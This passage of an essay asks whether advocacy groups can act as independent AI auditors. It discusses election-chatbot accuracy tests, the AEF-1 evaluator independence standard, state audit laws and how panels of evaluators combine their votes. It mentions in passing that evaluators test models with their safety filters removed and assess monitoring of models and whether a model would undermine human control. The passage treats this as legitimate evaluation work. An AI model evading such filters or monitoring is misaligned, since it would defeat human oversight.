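Meta objected because the testers had used application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software developers build a model into their own products, instead of the apps that the public uses. A Meta spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said this made the analysis "meaningless", because Llama 2 was a model for developers and voters would not use it to ask about elections.

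Proof News had partly anticipated this. It listed the small sample as a limitation and said the consumer versions "may or may not perform better when tested on similar questions". It tested through developer interfaces because many developers use them to build apps, so voters may encounter the models without knowing it, and because researchers routinely test through them.

Meta was right that the test didn't show how often its own consumer app misled voters. Companies often add election safeguards to their apps, such as a link to an official website, that can be missing when developers connect to the model directly. But Meta went too far in calling the test "meaningless", because voters may also use Llama 2 through other companies' apps, where being given the wrong polling place would do them the same harm.

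Either side could have shown who was right about voters by repeating the 26 questions in the app, which would have taken an afternoon. If the app had got 15 or so wrong, Meta's objection would have made little practical difference. Proof News should have rewritten its headline if the app had got only two wrong, since most voters would have been much safer than the article suggested. Proof News followed the rule about embarrassing facts by printing the limitation, but it probably should have run the extra test as well, given how little time it would have taken.

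The companies could help by publishing how people reach their models. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.51% were about elections or voting. In the United States, about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. These figures are useful, but they cover only Anthropic's own app. They leave out voters who encounter Claude inside another company's product, the group to whom a test through the developer interface would be most relevant.

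A more recent election test shows how to report a mixed result. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 29% of chatbots' answers to general voting questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. The report gives the breakdown next to that figure, with 16% incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. ISD concluded that 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter. In two of the worst answers, a model called Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

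ISD could truthfully have reported only the 29% total. Because it also listed the parts separately, a company can't easily accuse it of inflating the total, and a reader who thinks incomplete answers are harmless can use the 12% figure instead.

### Keeping the claim as narrow as the test

Each of these organisations produced at least one finding that held up well. The Samurai did tip up on the short course, X did place the advertisements beside the posts, Grok did make millions of sexualised images, and the language models did give wrong answers through the developer interface. Problems arose when somebody stretched a finding beyond what the test had measured. Tipping up "on our harder course" became tipping up "easily", a few screenshots were used to suggest a pattern, and results from the developer interface were treated as results from the apps on people's phones.

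The claims that held up best also gave outsiders something to check. CCDH published its sample size and total, so the *Times* could compare its own count with them. Consumers Union had described its change of course in print, and that persuaded Kozinski and the ten judges who joined him. Media Matters was in the weakest position because readers learned about the refreshing from the company it had criticised.

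Declaring a cause seems to have made much less difference. Consumers Union openly called for a ban on the Samurai, and Suzuki used the enthusiasm of Consumers Union's staff as evidence against the organisation. Media Matters was widely known to be liberal, and X still sued it. Disclosure may have helped some readers, but they couldn't learn from it how many runs the Samurai had made or how often a tester had refreshed a page.

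Court cases are a poor guide to which tests were sound. Suzuki's case ended without a verdict, and the long litigation over Media Matters has mostly been about where to hold the trial and which documents to hand over. The judge who dismissed X's earlier suit against CCDH didn't find that its research was sound. An angry company that can afford lawyers can sue over a sound test, and a small evaluator that can't pay for eight years of litigation might withdraw a good result.

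These four cases cannot show how often campaigning organisations' tests go wrong, or whether campaigners do worse than companies or universities. This section covers them because they attracted attention and left records, which unchallenged tests, good or bad, rarely do. Answering both questions would require rerunning a random sample of published tests from all three groups.

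## Can an organisation with a declared cause act as an auditor?

Drivers who read that the Suzuki Samurai was "Not Acceptable" could look up other reviews before buying a car. An audit should spare people from having to do that. Suppose a city will put the invented company's chatbot on its website only if an auditor confirms that at least 95% of its answers about voting are correct. The group that campaigns for access to voting has already tested chatbots, so it applies to be the auditor. Its director told the state legislature last month that no chatbot was fit to advise voters.

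The group collects 300 new answers and finds 13 clear errors, plus six answers that careful markers disagree about. If only the clear errors count, 4.3% of the answers are wrong and the company's claim holds. If the disputed answers count too, the rate is 6.3% and the claim fails. In a test report, the group could print both figures and let the city choose. As the auditor, it has to say whether the claim holds, and a "yes" would embarrass its director. (With so few answers, "insufficient evidence" might be the fairest verdict.)

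Even if the city knew all about the director's speech, it wouldn't know what to do with the six disputed answers. It would have to mark them again itself, which is the work it hired an auditor to avoid.

An auditor that has argued on the developer's side has the same difficulty in reverse. Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. If Common Sense Media later had to judge whether OpenAI's products were safe for children, a failing grade would embarrass its ally and probably itself.

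### What people rely on an audit for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) is the fullest proposal for audits of AI companies. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information, and their audits should give justified confidence even to people who strongly distrust AI companies. An auditor with a cause would also have to convince people who distrust the cause, such as an official who thinks fears about AI are overblown.

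Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

METR's work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of current practice. METR (2026) based a preliminary assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. A note on independence at the top covers payment and editing, but not METR's beliefs about AI.

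The four levels describe how far an auditor has to trust the company, not how far everyone else has to trust the auditor. On the latter, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence". Their main safeguards are disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms. These safeguards deal with money, contracts and careers, but an auditor who sincerely fears AI may hold that view without being under anyone's influence.

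### Disclosing, stepping aside and refusing

Professionals whose judgement others rely on usually respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it, stepping aside or turning down the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside AI companies could be required to disclose relevant financial, professional or personal conflicts, as financial auditing firms do. Bak-Coleman points out that American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines go further. A panel member with ties to a company whose drug competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

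The strictest remedy is to refuse work that creates a conflict of interest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American financial auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services that could compromise their impartiality. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar independent verification organisations (IVOs) from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. Under such a rule, Apollo, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, might have to choose between some of its customers and some of its evaluations.

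These remedies suit financial conflicts because people can sell shares and end contracts, but they can't drop a belief in time for an audit. An employee with unusually strong views can hand the work to a colleague who doesn't share them, but in a campaigning organisation most colleagues joined because they do. The organisation's best remedy is therefore to refuse the work, at least on the subject of its campaign. The voting group could still audit whether the chatbot company deletes users' addresses as promised, since the group has no particular stake in the answer.

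An organisation's convictions can also create a financial conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues say that an IVO shouldn't earn more for finding more failures. Donations can reward an auditor for finding failures even without a contract, as Consumers Union's fundraising with the Samurai result showed. A campaigning group that wanted to audit could promise not to use its audits in appeals for money. That would remove one financial incentive, but the group's beliefs could still influence its audits.

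### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's attempt to define what makes a third-party evaluation independent. The Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio helped to develop the standard, and METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed. Evaluators therefore largely wrote their own rules, which is common in a young profession but gives outsiders good reason to read them closely.

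*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises AEF-1 as setting minimum conditions for access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods. Evaluators need at least to be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

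SecureBio explains how it meets these conditions. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and for another without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. If its access was too limited to judge something important, it says so in its public report. It accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but never accepts payment that depends on the result, and each public report discloses whether it was paid.

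AEF-1 requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and that evaluators disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Kalkar and colleagues praise its guidance that people should step aside if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in the company.

The general duty to disclose conflicts is broad enough that a conscientious evaluator could list a strongly held belief. But the checklist question that Bak-Coleman quotes is about employment, and the conflicts SecureBio names in explaining its compliance are funding and control by developers. An evaluator who hoped governments would ban the product could answer such questions truthfully without mentioning that hope. Kalkar and colleagues borrow AEF-1's rule on shares but say that political and ideological conflicts need more research.

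### Bak-Coleman's five objections

Bak-Coleman argued in a December 2026 post that AEF-1 has many gaps even in its treatment of money and personal ties. The post criticises the standard for not engaging, in about 19 pages, with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and for drawing about a third of its 39 references from its authors' own work.

The most concrete objection is about evaluators' job ties to developers. The question in AEF-1's checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so it misses people who have just left, recent consultants and anyone with a job offer. An evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, but the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source for this is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks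 anyway. In another case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says that report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could copy that rule and add a question about job offers. It is hard to see a good argument against this.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a rival of the company under test from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum had already gone further in its September open letter, *Minimum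 Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), where it asked that frontier companies in general not own or govern embedded evaluators, or have other significant commercial business with them. That would exclude an evaluator that a rival controlled, though perhaps not one in which a rival held a small stake.

The objection about family, friends and colleagues is harder to satisfy. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with funding from the father's charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose would still cover it, and an honest brother would comply, but a checklist is most useful with people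 who need prompting. A question about siblings would be easy to add, but one about friends could disqualify many evaluators because the field is small.

The fourth objection is that the brother worries the company won't invite him back if he is too critical. Disclosure can't do much about this, because every evaluator who depends on a company for access has the same worry. METR has published weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring and still has agreements with both, so criticism doesn't always end a relationship. Having someone other than the company assign the evaluators would be a firmer solution.

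Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could reasonably ask their largest donors about such stakes and publish the answers. Some donors might refuse, and an evaluator would then have to decide whether it could do without their money.

All five objections concern money, jobs and relationships, so an evaluator could close every loophole on Bak-Coleman's list and still be certain, before testing began, that the model was dangerous.

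### Independence in state law

American states have started to write auditor independence into law, and Kalkar and colleagues summarise two statutes. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have their handling of catastrophic risks audited every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't specify a body to approve them. Under California's SB 813, from September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but no company has to hire one.

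A campaigning group funded by donations, such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, could probably pass Illinois's financial test more easily than a commercial auditor. METR is a harder case because it gets free use of companies' models, and somebody will have to decide whether an evaluator with that benefit is financially independent.

California's word "independence" has no such limit, so the agency could read it to cover an applicant's beliefs. The agency would then need a way to tell applicants who hold opinions from those whose opinions decide their findings. If it turned away groups because it disliked their politics, it would probably be sued.

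These decisions matter because a favourable verdict can be valuable to a company. Under a Connecticut pilot programme, companies that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A draft federal bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, which would presumably also protect an auditor whose convictions had unknowingly biased its judgement.

### Requiring neutrality

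Kalkar and colleagues would let IVOs hold opinions about AI, but not favour a particular finding. Regulators, courts and insurers will act on the findings, and few of them can repeat the audit, so they need an auditor that was open to either result. Similarly, a patient would not want a laboratory to analyse their blood if its staff were campaigning for more diagnoses of the disease in question.

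Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Share ownership leaves a record, but an expert may not realise that a belief is influencing what they notice. Forensic scientists had to develop safeguards because skill and good intentions didn't protect them from such bias.

An oversight body can check whether an evaluator's beliefs affect its marking, rather than examine the beliefs themselves. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving evaluators proficiency tests, hidden among their ordinary work where possible. For example, the body could add the same 400 chatbot answers to an evaluator's marking queue twice, some weeks apart, under the names of two different companies. If the evaluator marks 15% of them as harmful under one name and 9% under the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. To detect a general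 fear of AI, the body could use answers whose correct marks a varied panel had already agreed on, and count how often the evaluator was too harsh.

Such tests would catch biased marking, but they would miss a loaded question or an evaluator who stops searching as soon as the result looks right. Kalkar and colleagues address the choice of question partly by having lawmakers, rather than IVOs, decide which risks call for an independent evaluation. The IVO would record its plan before testing. The oversight body would also inspect a mixture of random cases, high-stakes cases and those that attracted credible complaints. An IVO that had drawn unsupported conclusions would have to pay for the extra work.

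A campaigning organisation could in principle pass all of this, and it would deserve some credit if it did. But if it then certified a product that its members wanted banned, they would be furious, and everybody involved would know that in advance.

### Relying on many evaluators with different views

Some people doubt that anyone is neutral about AI, and would rather have several evaluators with different declared views check one another. Their strongest argument is that an auditor with no stated cause still has opinions about which mistakes are worse, but readers don't know what those opinions are. A group that fears losing control of AI and a group that thinks the fear is silly would each have a motive to find errors the other missed.

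Evaluation is an established profession that openly includes values among its duties. In its guiding principles, the American Evaluation Association asks evaluators to contribute to the common good and a just society, alongside principles on integrity and systematic inquiry. It acknowledges that the principles may sometimes conflict. But it says they are not rules for punishing violators, so they are a weak model for audits that courts and insurers may rely on.

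In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints, and to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company employees. Publishing these disagreements would show readers which findings depend on judgement. However, the companies would still choose the evaluators, and a company could select critics who hold different views but are all lenient.

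Variety is also hard to find in a field that could become a "monoculture", as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned. Suppose 20 teams are qualified to test a frontier model and 16 of them share an outlook. If an administrator picks three at random, the chance that all three share it is

16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 ≈ 49%.

The administrator could reserve one place for the other four teams. But Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release a new model about every two months. Five labs would release about 30 models a year, so each of the four teams would have to cover seven or eight.

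Training more teams would help, provided they could run their own tests. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the cases, people who designed an evaluation without controlling its computers, funding or model access were at most partly independent. A panel can therefore look diverse even though most of its members have only supplied questions for someone else's test.

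Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems with panels of experts, raises a different objection in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, which is that a perfectly balanced headcount of opinions can get in the way of finding dispassionate people who understand several perspectives. It uses named experts because they have reputations to protect. That should discourage them from giving in to a company, but an expert who is famous for one opinion may also damage their reputation by abandoning it.

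Even a well-chosen panel has to turn several opinions into one decision. Suppose three evaluators each wrongly object to a safe model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. About 27% of safe models will fail if all three must approve, but only 2.8% will if two approvals are enough. Suppose each evaluator also wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time. Requiring all three approvals lets through one dangerous model in 1,000, while requiring two lets through 28. Whoever picks the rule has to decide which mistake is worse, which is the sort of value judgement the panel was meant to balance.

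### Dividing the work

Another possibility is to divide the work. Campaigners would choose questions, search for failures and argue for new laws, all of which conviction helps, and a body without a cause would certify whether a product met the standard. This would make good use of campaigners who keep looking after others give up, and campaigners wouldn't have to hide what they want.

In the voting example, the group might send the certifier 40 questions that the chatbot had answered wrongly. The certifier asks each one again, and 31 fail a second time. It then draws 1,000 questions at random from those that voters have asked, so the group's choice of questions doesn't affect the measured error rate. The chatbot gets 30 of these wrong, a rate of 3%. The certifier can report that the company's 95% claim holds and attach a list of the 31 failures for the company to fix.

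Kalkar and colleagues propose much of what such a system would need. The organisations that apply the rules would neither set them nor oversee themselves. Companies would pay into a common fund but could not choose their evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also calls for a separate body to handle accreditation and funding, because safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies select. A campaigning group could contribute by filing a credible complaint, which can trigger a review of an IVO's work under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme.

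But a body without a cause can still be badly biased. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no political cause to promote. Banks paid them for ratings and could go elsewhere if they didn't get the top grade. The agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages. A large consultancy that certified AI models for a fee would face the same temptation, so the common fund matters at least as much as the absence of a cause.

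Convictions can also shape the standard before the certifier applies it. Kalkar and colleagues complain that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under such a law, a neutral auditor could approve a chatbot that sent thousands of voters to the wrong polling place. Campaigners will and should lobby over the standard too, but lawmakers ought to settle it in public rather than leave it to whoever writes the test.

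The division works best when the standard is clear. Almost any competent person can check a registration deadline, so the city should have little trouble finding a certifier with no opinion about chatbots. Very few people know how to test whether a model would undermine human control, and many of them learned because they were worried about it. They also have no settled standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own metrics, which seems unavoidable at this stage but gives auditors a lot of scope to act on their convictions.

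Many of the bodies that Kalkar and colleagues describe don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to admit when no reliable method exists for answering a question, and they want regulators to treat findings as evidence, not verdicts. An evaluator that fears that humans will lose control of AI can work well under those terms, because it can publish what it tried and what happened, and decline to issue a certificate that nobody yet knows how to justify.
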